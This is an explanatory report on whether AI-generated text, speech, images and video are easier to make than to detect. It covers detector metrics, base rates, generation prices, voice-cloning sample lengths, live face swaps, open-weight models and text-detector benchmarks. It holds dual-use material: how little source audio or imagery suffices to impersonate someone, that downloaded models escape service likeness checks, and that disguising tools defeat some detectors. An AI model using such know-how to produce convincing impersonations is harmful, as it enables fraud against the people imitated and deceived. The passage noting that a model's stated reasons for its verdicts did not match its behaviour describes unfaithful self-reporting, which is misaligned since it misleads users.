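# AI-generated text, audio, images and video: where making them is easier than detecting them

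## What does it mean for generation to outpace detection, and how is it measured?

Generative AI models write essays, imitate voices, compose music, and produce pictures and video that can pass for recordings of real events. Synthetic content is anything such a model has made, wholly or in part. Detectors are programs that score how likely an item is to be synthetic, and universities, newsrooms and online platforms already use them. The generation-detection gap is the difference between how easily someone can make convincing synthetic content in a medium and how reliably anyone can recognise it. The question here is whether the gap is regularly wider in some of four media (text, audio, images and video) than in others.

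Many people think generation has pulled ahead everywhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of security threats, conclude that the fidelity of generated content has outpaced human detection in all four media. Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, said in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes now evade tools he created. (A deepfake is, strictly, synthetic or altered media showing a real person, though many authors use the word for any AI-made picture, clip or recording.)

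"Outpaced" can mean that making is now easier than detecting, or that the gap between them is growing. The second claim is less certain than it sounds. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) tested people on faces from older and newer generators and found that the newer faces were not necessarily harder to spot. The first claim also depends on how one interprets the results. Zhang and colleagues describe people's 62% success rate on AI images as near chance, although guessing would give 50%.

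### How models make each medium, and what a detector does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Many earlier ones were GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network produced pictures while a second learned to distinguish them from real ones. Video models have to generate a whole series of frames and keep objects and movement consistent between them. Speech models take a text and a recording of someone's voice and produce a voice clone, the text spoken in that voice. VALL-E, an early system of this kind, needed about three seconds of recorded speech.

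A detector computes a score from a finished item's features and calls the item synthetic if the score passes a threshold set by the user or vendor. *A Practical Synthesis of Detecting AI-Generated Textual, Visual, and Audio Content* (Cao, 2025) surveys these features. Text detectors often measure how predictable each word is to a reference language model. Image detectors look for regular patterns that generation leaves in the pixels or their frequencies, audio detectors for unnatural transitions in the waveform or spectrogram, and video detectors for motion or faces that change implausibly between frames. In every medium, developers also train neural networks on labelled examples without specifying which features to use. Because these networks learn from the output of particular generators, they are less reliable on output from others.

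All of these methods are passive detection, which judges an item from its own features. The alternative is to mark content when it is made, with a hidden watermark or a signed provenance record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence. Passive detection can be applied to any item but gives only a probability, and a clean result does not show that the item is authentic, since it may come from a generator new to the detector. A recovered mark is much stronger evidence of origin, but marks exist only where the generator's operator took part in the marking, so a missing mark does not show whether an item is AI-generated.

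### Who is trying to tell, and under what conditions

Whether AI-generated media can be detected involves at least three questions: whether people can tell by looking or listening, whether software can, and whether either can under the conditions in which the item actually turns up. People do better than software in some tests and worse in others. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that leading general-purpose AI models outperformed people on portraits, while *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people outperformed specialised detectors on short videos.

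Detectors with good results of either kind can still fail in use, because real items are often short, compressed, cropped or edited, and sometimes live. Among the image detectors that Jia and colleagues compare, one scored 79.2% overall on a test set of shared and re-digitised images, but only 0.1% on fakes that had been re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, argue that a video call can weaken detection in several ways at once: a newer generator no longer leaves the flicker or odd blinking that older detectors relied on, and the call's compression removes much of the remaining evidence. Detection during a live call also has to be fast. A benchmark counts a correct alarm as a success even if, in a real scam, it would come too late to stop the victim sending money.

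### The measures

Most published figures are based on two rates. The detection rate (also "true positive rate" or "recall") is the share of synthetic items that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Some papers use these terms differently. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) treats genuine clips as the positive class, so its "false positive rate" of 26.68% is the share of manipulated clips that viewers accepted, which most detector papers would call misses.

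Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it depends on the mix of real and fake items in the test. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the images are fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would be 79% accurate. Some detectors in the paper did answer "fake" almost every time.

AUROC avoids the problem by measuring the probability that a detector gives a random synthetic item a higher score than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers can calculate it without choosing a threshold, but people using a detector have to choose one. The equal error rate, standard in speech research, is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and raises false alarms equally often. A third option is to fix the false positive rate at a tolerable level, often 1%, and report the detection rate there. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*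 (2026) recommends this because a detector with a strong AUROC can be useless once its threshold is strict enough that it rarely flags genuine items. NIST, the US standards institute, lists all three measures in its evaluation plan for text detectors.

Studies of people often use the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to discriminate from a habit of answering one way. The formula is

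d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the detection rate, F is the false positive rate, and z converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1). Someone who catches 84% of fakes with 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0 however often they answer "fake". A companion measure, the criterion c, records which way the answers lean.

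In the portrait study, human participants caught 84.7% of the AI portraits and accepted 85.7% of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits but accepted only 31.8% of the real photographs. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model, so the model was worse at telling the two apart despite catching more fakes. Training studies also need to measure both rates, since a course on spotting fakes may only teach people to call more images fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) showed its trainees 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, and still found that d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant shift in the criterion.

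Extremely high values of d′ are suspect. A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, adds half a hit and half a false alarm. With that adjustment, a person who judged 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine clips without a mistake would score about 6.6. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* reports an average of 7.01 for its human participants, so its finding that people beat the software needs other evidence.

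If the scores of synthetic and genuine items follow two normal curves of equal width, one can convert between these measures. *Represented but misread* (2026), for instance, gets d′ by multiplying z(AUROC) by the square root of 2. The same idealised detector then looks like this:

| d′ | AUROC | Equal error rate | Fakes caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 37% |
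| 3 | 0.98 | 7% | 75% |

A vendor could truthfully describe the detector in the middle row as having an AUROC of 0.92, as 84% accurate on a balanced test, or as catching 37% of fakes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a text detector with an AUROC of 0.95 is better than a speech detector with an equal error rate of 8%. The speech detector is better under the idealised curves, but real scores rarely follow those curves, and the difference in difficulty between the two test sets may be larger than the difference between the detectors. Jia and colleagues decline to pool results from different protocols even within images and video.

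### Why the base rate changes everything

None of these measures gives the chance that a particular alarm is right. That chance, called precision, depends on how common synthetic items are where the detector is running. If π is the share of items that are synthetic, then

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes, wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, and runs on 100,000 items. If half the items are fake, it flags 45,000 fakes and 500 genuine items, so about 99% of the items it flags are fake. If one in a thousand is fake, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 999 of the 99,900 genuine items, so only about 8% of the items it flags are fake, even though its AUROC is the same.

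Ho and colleagues work through this case for fraudulent calls and messages. Precision is 47.6% when one in a hundred is fake and 0.9% when one in ten thousand is. With one fake in a thousand, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%. Catching more fakes would barely help, since even a detector that caught all of them would be right in only about 9% of its alarms at the original false positive rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found the same effect in image detectors. With 1% of images synthetic, a single detector had a precision of 0.57, while an ensemble of several had 0.13 because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. Ignoring how rare fakes are when judging a detector's alarms is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980.

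Actual base rates vary widely. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 490,000 English-language webpages. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of pages, and over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. It also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which the Pew Research Center's methodology treats as probable false alarms. On .com sites, the detector flagged roughly 1.1% of pages in 2021 and 2022 and 9.4% in the 2026 samples. On .edu sites, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.0%. If false positive rates have held steady, about one in nine flags on .com pages is now wrong, compared with roughly half on .edu pages.

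At the other extreme, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. "Fake" here may well include more than synthetic content. But if he is anywhere near right, a detector's alarm about a viral clip deserves far more trust than the same alarm about an ordinary phone call.

### When an item is only partly synthetic

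Much real content mixes human and AI work, but the arithmetic so far assumes that every item is either synthetic or genuine. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked the model to change their own text. Each paragraph can still be labelled if a person writes one and a model writes the next, but if a model rephrases a person's paragraph, no word-by-word label is correct, because the ideas are the person's and the wording is the model's.

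Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much a detector's score depends on what counts as AI text. They had 99 people write with and without AI help in an editor that logged the source of every word, and kept 362 texts. They then varied the share of AI-written words at which a text counts as AI. Changing this threshold between 10% and 50%, a range they consider plausible, changed one standard detector's F1 score (a 0-to-1 average of precision and detection rate) by 0.07 on their own texts and by as much as 0.8 on another dataset.

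False positives shift in the same way. With the line at 50%, a document could be up to half AI-written and still count as "human". The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged 11.5% and 15.5% of these "human" documents. A verdict of "mixed" also counted as "AI", so some of these errors are probably cases where the detector correctly noticed AI passages.

Light edits cause the opposite confusion. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, edit human peer reviews to different degrees. At a 0.1% false positive rate, two detectors flagged at most 2.5% of the reviews with minimal to extensive edits. Whether that is a very poor result or a very good one depends on whether the rule bans AI or allows polishing. Newer detectors such as EditLens estimate how much a text has been edited. *SnapJudge* (2026) does this about as well and leaves users to set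 the threshold by how much editing they will accept.

Images, audio and video can also be partly synthetic. A phone photo may have one retouched corner, a dubbed video joins real footage to a synthetic voice, and a face swap replaces only one person's face. Jia and colleagues propose calling an item synthetic only if a generative step materially changed the property someone is asking about. By that rule, the dubbed video is genuine evidence of who was in the room but synthetic evidence of what they said. I think this is the right approach for a newsroom, but it leaves a "percentage of synthetic videos detected" with no fixed meaning until someone states the question.

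### What would show a systematic difference

To show that the gap depends on the medium, researchers would need to hold most other factors constant. They would need to compare software detection rates at the same low false positive rate, on unseen generators of similar age, after the compression and editing that each medium normally undergoes, and with a stated rule for partly synthetic items. For human detection, they would need to compare d′ from similar participants with similar time to decide. They would also need to measure the money, skill and source material required to reach a given level of deception in each medium. Few tests come close to meeting these conditions. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of audio, images and video that circulated in 2024, leaves out text.

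The differences between media would also have to be larger than those within each medium. On a single image benchmark, Jia and colleagues list accuracies from 41.2% to 95.9% depending on the detector, so a ten-point difference between the average image detector and the average speech detector would mean little. Finding the same ordering of media in several independent datasets, even with different generators and detectors, would be persuasive. If the ordering reverses when the clips are shorter or more heavily compressed, the cause is length or compression, and the medium only seemed to be the cause because its items tend to be short or compressed.

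## How easy is it to make convincing content in each medium?

At the end of 2026, anyone with a credit card can make convincing text, speech, images or short videos within minutes. Ten seconds of good video costs as much as a hundred or more 500-word messages, but that is still a few dollars at most, so the difference hardly matters for a single hoax. Price and speed matter to someone who wants thousands of items, while someone who wants one very good fake has to think more about source material, skill and failed attempts.

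The table uses list prices from the second half of 2026. A downloadable model (also called "open-weight") is one whose files anyone can copy and run on their own computer.

| | 500-word message | Minute of cloned speech | Photorealistic image | Ten seconds of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.03–3.4 cents | 4–8 cents | 0.5–21 cents | $0.35–4 |
| Time to make | about 7 seconds (assumed) | about 5 seconds | 1–60 seconds | 40 seconds to 7 minutes |
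| Needed to imitate a person | some of their writing | 2–15 seconds of speech | one photograph | one photograph |
| Hardware for a small downloadable model | laptop | laptop | gaming PC | gaming PC, with long waits |
| Best downloadable model | widely available | well behind the leader | 18th of 165 | 2nd of 31 |
| Works live | yes, in a chat | yes | does not apply | face swaps only |

### Price and speed

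Companies charge for text by the token. *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, equates 150 words with about 825 characters, so a 500-word message has about 2,750 characters. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* counts four characters as roughly one token, which makes the message about 690 tokens long. In November 2026, the models on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list cost $0.50 to $50 per million output tokens, or 0.03 to 3.4 cents per message. Models that reason before answering can cost several times more, since companies usually bill the reasoning as output.

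ElevenLabs, a speech company, charges 4 to 8 cents a minute of generated speech. Google Cloud's "instant custom voice" works out at 5 cents a minute, twice the price of its standard high-definition voices (*Text-to-Speech pricing*). Speech models also produce speech much faster than people talk. Modular, which runs the speech model Inworld TTS 1 for customers, reports about 153 characters per second, so a minute of speech takes five to six seconds to generate. For music, Google charges 8 cents for a full song.

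Image prices vary more and are a poor guide to quality. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked 165 models by blind votes. The top model, from OpenAI, cost 21 cents per image. Meta's Muse Image came seventh at one cent, while Recraft V4 Pro came 55th at 25 cents. Z-Image Turbo, which can be downloaded, cost half a cent. It takes about a second per image, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 can take a minute, according to Skila AI's blog post *I Ranked Every AI Image Model by Speed*.

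Video is the slowest and most expensive medium to generate. Ten seconds from Pika H3 Flex, one of the cheaper models, cost 35 cents in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a ranking of downloadable models. Google charges $4 for ten seconds of high-definition video from the standard version of Veo 3.1. Among models current in early 2026, average waiting times ranged from 39 seconds for Vidu Q2 to 448 seconds for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, which does not give the length of the clips. Changing real footage can cost less than generating a scene. ElevenLabs charges $2.20 to dub a minute of video into another language in the speaker's own voice, while a minute of fully generated video from most leading models costs $6 or more.

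### A thousand of each

Suppose someone orders 1,000 items in each medium, pays list price, accepts every first attempt and waits for each item before ordering the next.

- **Text:** 1,000 messages from GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced OpenAI model, cost about $7. At 100 tokens a second, an assumed but ordinary speed, they take just under two hours.
- **Speech:** 1,000 minutes of cloned speech, or nearly 17 hours of talk, cost about $50 at Google Cloud's price and take an hour and a half at Inworld's speed.
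- **Images:** 1,000 images cost $5 and take about 17 minutes with Z-Image Turbo. With GPT Image 2 they cost $211 and could take 17 hours.
- **Video:** 1,000 ten-second clips from xAI's Grok Imagine cost $700 at $4.20 a minute. They take about 31 hours if each needs the model's average of 110 seconds.

The times in this estimate are less certain than the costs. Services accept many requests at once, so someone who kept thirty video requests running would finish in about an hour. The costs depend on how many attempts fail. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models, lists reruns among the expenses that buyers forget. If only one clip in five is usable, the videos cost $3,500. If every message is usable, the text still costs $7, so video costs 500 times as much as text per usable item, up from 100 times.

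### Source material, skill and hardware

A speech model can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. Artificial Analysis clones its test voices from 5 to 15 seconds of speech when a model limits the sample length, and Modular gives a range of 2 to 15 seconds for Inworld's models. A voicemail greeting is long enough, but a noisy phone message may give a worse clone than the professional recordings Artificial Analysis uses.

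A short sample of speech is enough to clone a voice because the model does not have to learn to talk from it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) explains that one network condenses the sample into a numerical description of the voice. A second network, already trained to pronounce text, combines that description with the new words, and a third turns the result into sound.

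One photograph is enough to imitate a person's face. Many image models accept pictures alongside the written prompt, and including one adds about a tenth of a cent to the price of generating an image with Google's Nano Banana Pro. Image-to-video models can animate a single still. A text model needs a writing sample only if the message has to sound like a particular person.

Commercial services take little skill to use, since the user mostly types a description. They have also removed some of the manual work. A user who asked earlier image models for four options got one picture divided into four and lost resolution by cropping it. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 fixed this.

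Running a downloadable model takes more effort, because the user has to install it and own suitable hardware. Kokoro, a speech model with 82 million parameters, is small enough for a laptop. The video model LTX-2.3 runs on consumer graphics cards with at least 12 GB of memory, according to RCTV's *AI Video Stack 2026*. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three downloadable models to make clips for *DF26*, a collection of real and generated videos for testing detectors. Each five-second clip took 3 to 33 minutes, even on a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory. LTX-2.3 was the fastest of the three, but it would be slower on a home computer.

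### Live calls

Synthetic speech is now fast enough for conversation. ElevenLabs reports a delay of about 75 milliseconds for its fastest model, which reads out text that a person or a language model supplies, and about 100 milliseconds for the fast version of its newest model. Its models that run a whole conversation take about 600 milliseconds to start speaking. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for a live voice, plus the cost of the model that generates the replies, so a ten-minute automated call costs a little over 50 cents. A human caller can also speak through ElevenLabs' voice changer for 12 cents a minute.

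Video models that generate a whole scene are too slow for a live video call. Even the fastest service in the early-2026 comparison took 39 seconds to return a clip. An impostor on a call would more likely swap the face in the webcam picture. Free programs could do this from one photograph in 2024, and Ho and colleagues note that newer ones no longer flicker. It is hard to say how good live swaps have become, because Artificial Analysis's video rankings compare finished clips.

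### What still limits each medium

Video models still generate only short clips. Moore (2025) wrote in *There is no God Tier video model* that people had come to expect 10 to 15 seconds with matching speech. As of May 2026, WaveSpeed's *Best AI Video Generator 2026* listed similar limits: 8 seconds for Veo 3.1, 10 for Kling 3.0 and 25 for Sora 2, which OpenAI was already retiring. People make longer videos by chaining clips. Atlas Cloud explains that a 40-second story made with Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 consists of four linked ten-second extensions, and a face or a room can change slightly at each link. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 reduces this problem by generating several shots in one pass, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. These limits don't prevent short fakes, such as an invented confession or announcement that fits into ten seconds.

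The main difficulty in faking speech is capturing what makes one speaker different from another. Sun and colleagues describe models that pronounce common words consistently but slip into a different accent on rare ones. Because training rewards a low average error, cloned voices also drift towards the typical human voice and lose personal traits. Habits such as a creaky voice or drawn-out phrase endings are hard to control because most systems set style for the whole utterance rather than sound by sound. ElevenLabs advertises its newest model as its most emotive and lets users add tags that direct the delivery, so conveying emotion in a prepared recording may be getting easier. Live impersonation is harder because voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another's voice, reproduces the target's tone but not reliably their accent. A caller with a different accent may still have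 to imitate the target's.

Garbled lettering used to give many AI images away. According to Duke University, GPT Image 2 plans the spelling and position of words before it draws them, which makes fake signs, receipts and screenshots easier to produce. Showing the same person in many images is still harder than making one good portrait. Someone who wants twenty holiday pictures of an invented woman has to keep her face, and perhaps her ring and tattoo, the same in all of them. Reference pictures help, but the maker still has to check every image.

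Language models have almost no technical limits when writing message-length text, but they lack private information. A flawlessly written email in a colleague's name may use first names when the colleague never does, or leave out what the colleague and the recipient discussed at lunch. Public facts are cheap to add. OpenAI charges one cent per web search, plus the tokens the model processes, so one search for each of the 1,000 messages would add at least $10 to the $7 bill. Private facts have to come from another source, such as a stolen mailbox.

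### How good are downloadable models?

Artificial Analysis shows people two results for the same prompt, without the models' names, and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If one model is Δ points ahead of another, the expected share of votes for it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The votes measure preference, and a picture can be attractive without being believable. Scores also cannot be compared between media, because every ranking has its own fixed point.

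The best downloadable image model in September was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1. It was 160 points behind the leader, so voters would choose it over the leader about 28% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* includes 84 speech models, of which 15 are downloadable. The best of those 15, Fish Audio S2 Pro, scores 1117, while Eleven v4, the leader in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, scores 1341. If both scores are on the same scale, Fish Audio S2 Pro would win about 22% of comparisons with Eleven v4.

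Video was in a similar position until the summer. In June 2026, the best downloadable model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, LTX-2.3 Fast, trailed the leader by 235 points. On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August, MiniMax H3, a downloadable model released in July, trailed the leader by only 7 points, which is almost an even match. The two leaderboards test different tasks, but LTX-2.3 Fast was also 236 points behind on the August one, so the gap narrowed because of the new model. People can now download a video model about as good as the best paid service, even though video is the most expensive medium.

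### Rules on faces and voices

When a company runs the model, it can check what users ask for. Voice-cloning services commonly make users confirm that the speaker has agreed, and some require a recording of the speaker saying so. Image and video services often refuse certain requests that involve real people. The service runs these checks, so they do not apply to a copy of the model on someone's own computer. MiniMax, for example, charges by the minute for videos from its H3 model and also publishes the model's files. A licence can forbid impersonation, but the developer cannot see what people make with a downloaded model.

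For *DF26*, Shykula and colleagues wanted clips of people speaking in public, including officials at podiums. They did not use the four commercial models for official statements, to avoid breaking the platform's terms. For the other scenes, the commercial services rejected only six requests and produced 794 clips. This is weak evidence about likeness rules, because the written prompts described a person's appearance and surroundings without using the source video as a starting image.

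The team used the three downloadable models to generate videos of official statements and to animate the first frame of each real video. Sixty-two of the real videos came from a collection of politicians and other public figures, so the three models produced 186 clips that began with a real picture of a public figure.

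## How well does software detect AI-written text?

Text costs less to generate than audio, images or video, and it gives a detector little to examine because it has no pixels or sound in which a generator could leave traces. A 500-word message contains only words that a person could also have typed. Even so, the best detectors now catch nearly everything that current models write from scratch, and they wrongly flag about one human text in ten thousand. They do much worse when a model has rewritten a person's draft, and some weaker detectors still flag so much human writing that a teacher could not safely act on their results.

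### Scoring how predictable the words are

Language models write by picking likely words, so the simplest detectors check how likely the words are. The detector runs the text through a language model of its own, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The score is the average logarithm of those probabilities:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of one half contributes −0.7 to the score, and one with a probability of one in a thousand contributes −6.9. AI text tends to score nearer zero than human text, because people more often choose words that the model gives a low probability.

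The subject also affects this score. A weather report written by a person is full of predictable words. A model asked for a story about an octopus who keeps a lighthouse will produce words that a detector without the request will rate as unlikely. Later methods therefore compare each word with what would be normal at that point in the text.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) makes this comparison with a measure called curvature. At every position, the detector's model has a full list of possible next tokens and their probabilities. From these lists, the program calculates the log-probability the text would have had on average if the model had drawn every token afresh (μ), and how much that figure would vary between draws (σ). The score is

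(log p(text) − μ) / σ

AI text tends to score well above zero because most substitutions would make it less probable, while human text tends to score closer to zero. An older program, DetectGPT, tested for the same pattern by altering the passage many times and rescoring it, which took far longer.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduced Binoculars, a method that uses two related language models. It measures how surprising the text is to one of them, then divides this by how surprising the two models' predictions are to each other at the same positions. The octopus story raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low. If the text's surprise averages 2.4 and the models' mutual surprise averages 3.0, the ratio is 0.8. For a person's story on the same theme, the ratio might be 2.9 over 3.0, or 0.97.

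### Training a classifier, or asking a chatbot

Most commercial detectors are neural networks trained on human writing and comparable texts by language models. Pangram adds a step called hard negative mining, in which developers search for human texts that the network wrongly flags and retrain it with those included, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025). It is less clear how GPTZero works. The same paper calls it a sentence-by-sentence classifier, while Epoch AI, a research institute, says it measures how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies through the text. GPTZero's code is not public, so outsiders have to judge it mainly by its results.

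General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 models one document at a time, with a plain request to judge whether a human or an AI wrote the prose and which of them had the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94% of the time.

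These models also explain their verdicts, but the explanations may not reflect how the verdicts were reached. About a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human-written texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before chatbots existed. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed. A teacher should be wary of quoting such an explanation as evidence against a student.

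Checking a text can cost more than generating it. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram charges 5 cents per 100 words for its newest model. At that price, checking a 500-word message costs 25 cents, while generating one costs at most 3.4 cents. Using GPT-6.1 Sol as a detector costs $27 per 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words, while generating 1,000 documents of that length with the same model would cost about $10.

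### Text written from scratch

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open detector trained on GPT-2 output. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from six genres, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, nearly all written before 2020. Four models wrote a matching passage for each.

For their main results, they chose the best threshold for every detector and genre using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. With this help, none of the commercial detectors flagged more than 2.4% of human passages or missed more than 7% of AI passages in any genre. Few users could repeat that, since they would need a labelled collection in each genre. The results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are closer to ordinary use:

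| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Originality.ai's worst result was on Claude Opus 4, because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for separating that model's text from human writing. With tuned thresholds, the detector missed under 5% of the model's passages in every genre.

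Epoch AI repeated the test on newer models, using the detectors' own verdicts as of June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages of about 500 words from short prompts. Pangram detected all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Of 495 human passages from before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

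The largest recent comparison, by Desai and colleagues, pooled 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. One of the researchers works for Pangram, whose detector was among those tested. That detector, Pangram 4.1, and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, with almost no false positives. Because the benchmarks are public, the general-purpose models might have seen them in training. The team therefore also tested the detectors on 200 stories that people published or models wrote after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

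Vendors report similar results on current models. Originality.ai's *AI Studies* page reports that its software detected all 1,000 texts by GPT-6 Astra in a test. The test included no human writing, so it doesn't show how often the software mistakes human writing for AI text.

Results are less consistent on RAID, a benchmark of over ten million documents that includes older models' output and texts deliberately altered to mislead detectors. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the company's own test, its detector missed 0.93% of the AI texts in a random sample from RAID. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Pangram 4 on RAID alongside a smaller open model from the same company. The open model caught 72% of the AI texts. Pangram 4 missed 4% of those and 36% of the rest, which works out at about 13%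 overall. The two tests may have included different shares of altered texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by either Pangram or GPTZero in a small check with 200 human texts from RAID and new AI texts from three recent models.

All these tests used AI text in a model's usual style. When Epoch AI asked the same three models to imitate particular authors, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was by far the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of those imitations. Counting a "mixed" verdict as a detection would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

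Detection rates vary widely for AI text that has been disguised by software. Pangram reports that its newest model catches 98.8% of texts disguised by 13 such tools. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's detection mostly held up against the one tool they tried, while GPTZero missed about half of the disguised texts in most genres. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero each caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten research abstracts after they were disguised. This was probably a much harder test, because abstracts are short and formulaic and a person had supplied the content.

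### False accusations

Pangram puts the false positive rate of its newest model at 0.0041%, or one in 24,000 documents. Outside tests are compatible with that rate. Visokay and colleagues ran the model on 20,100 webpages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, and it flagged two. A slightly later version flagged none of 9,687 human documents in the collection that Desai and colleagues used, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate as high as 0.03%. Those documents were in English and the team trusted them to be human-written, so the result does not establish the rate for other languages or machine-translated pages.

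A school that checks 10,000 honest essays a year would wrongly accuse about one student if its detector had a false positive rate of one in 10,000, and about 400 if the rate were 4%, which is what Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai.

Accuracy depends heavily on the detector. In a test by the Authors Guild, some detectors recognised all the human writing while others failed on every text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Originality.ai did well in that test, so its trouble with fiction in Epoch AI's test may be due to the version, settings or stories used.

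A threshold that works on one collection of texts can fail on another. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On webpages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

Users get more false positives if they treat a "mixed" verdict as proof of AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, which Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as AI made Pangram's false positive rate much higher. Counting them and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's about tenfold.

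When two detectors disagree about a text of unknown origin, nobody can tell which is right. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier Pangram model had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero labelled 10 as AI.

### Non-native writers, then and now

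The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Most of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

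Pangram 3.3 flags none of the same 91 essays. This is real progress, because a classifier trained on plenty of plain human English can learn that plainness is not a sign of AI. But the essays have been public since 2023, so developers have had years to tune their products on them. The sample is also small enough that a detector that wrongly flags 1% of such essays would have about a 40% chance of flagging none of the 91. Masrour and colleagues also say that Pangram 3.3 produces fewer false positives on non-native English than the previous version, released earlier the same year. A large new test on non-native writers would be better evidence than another run on the old essays.

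### Length, genre and language

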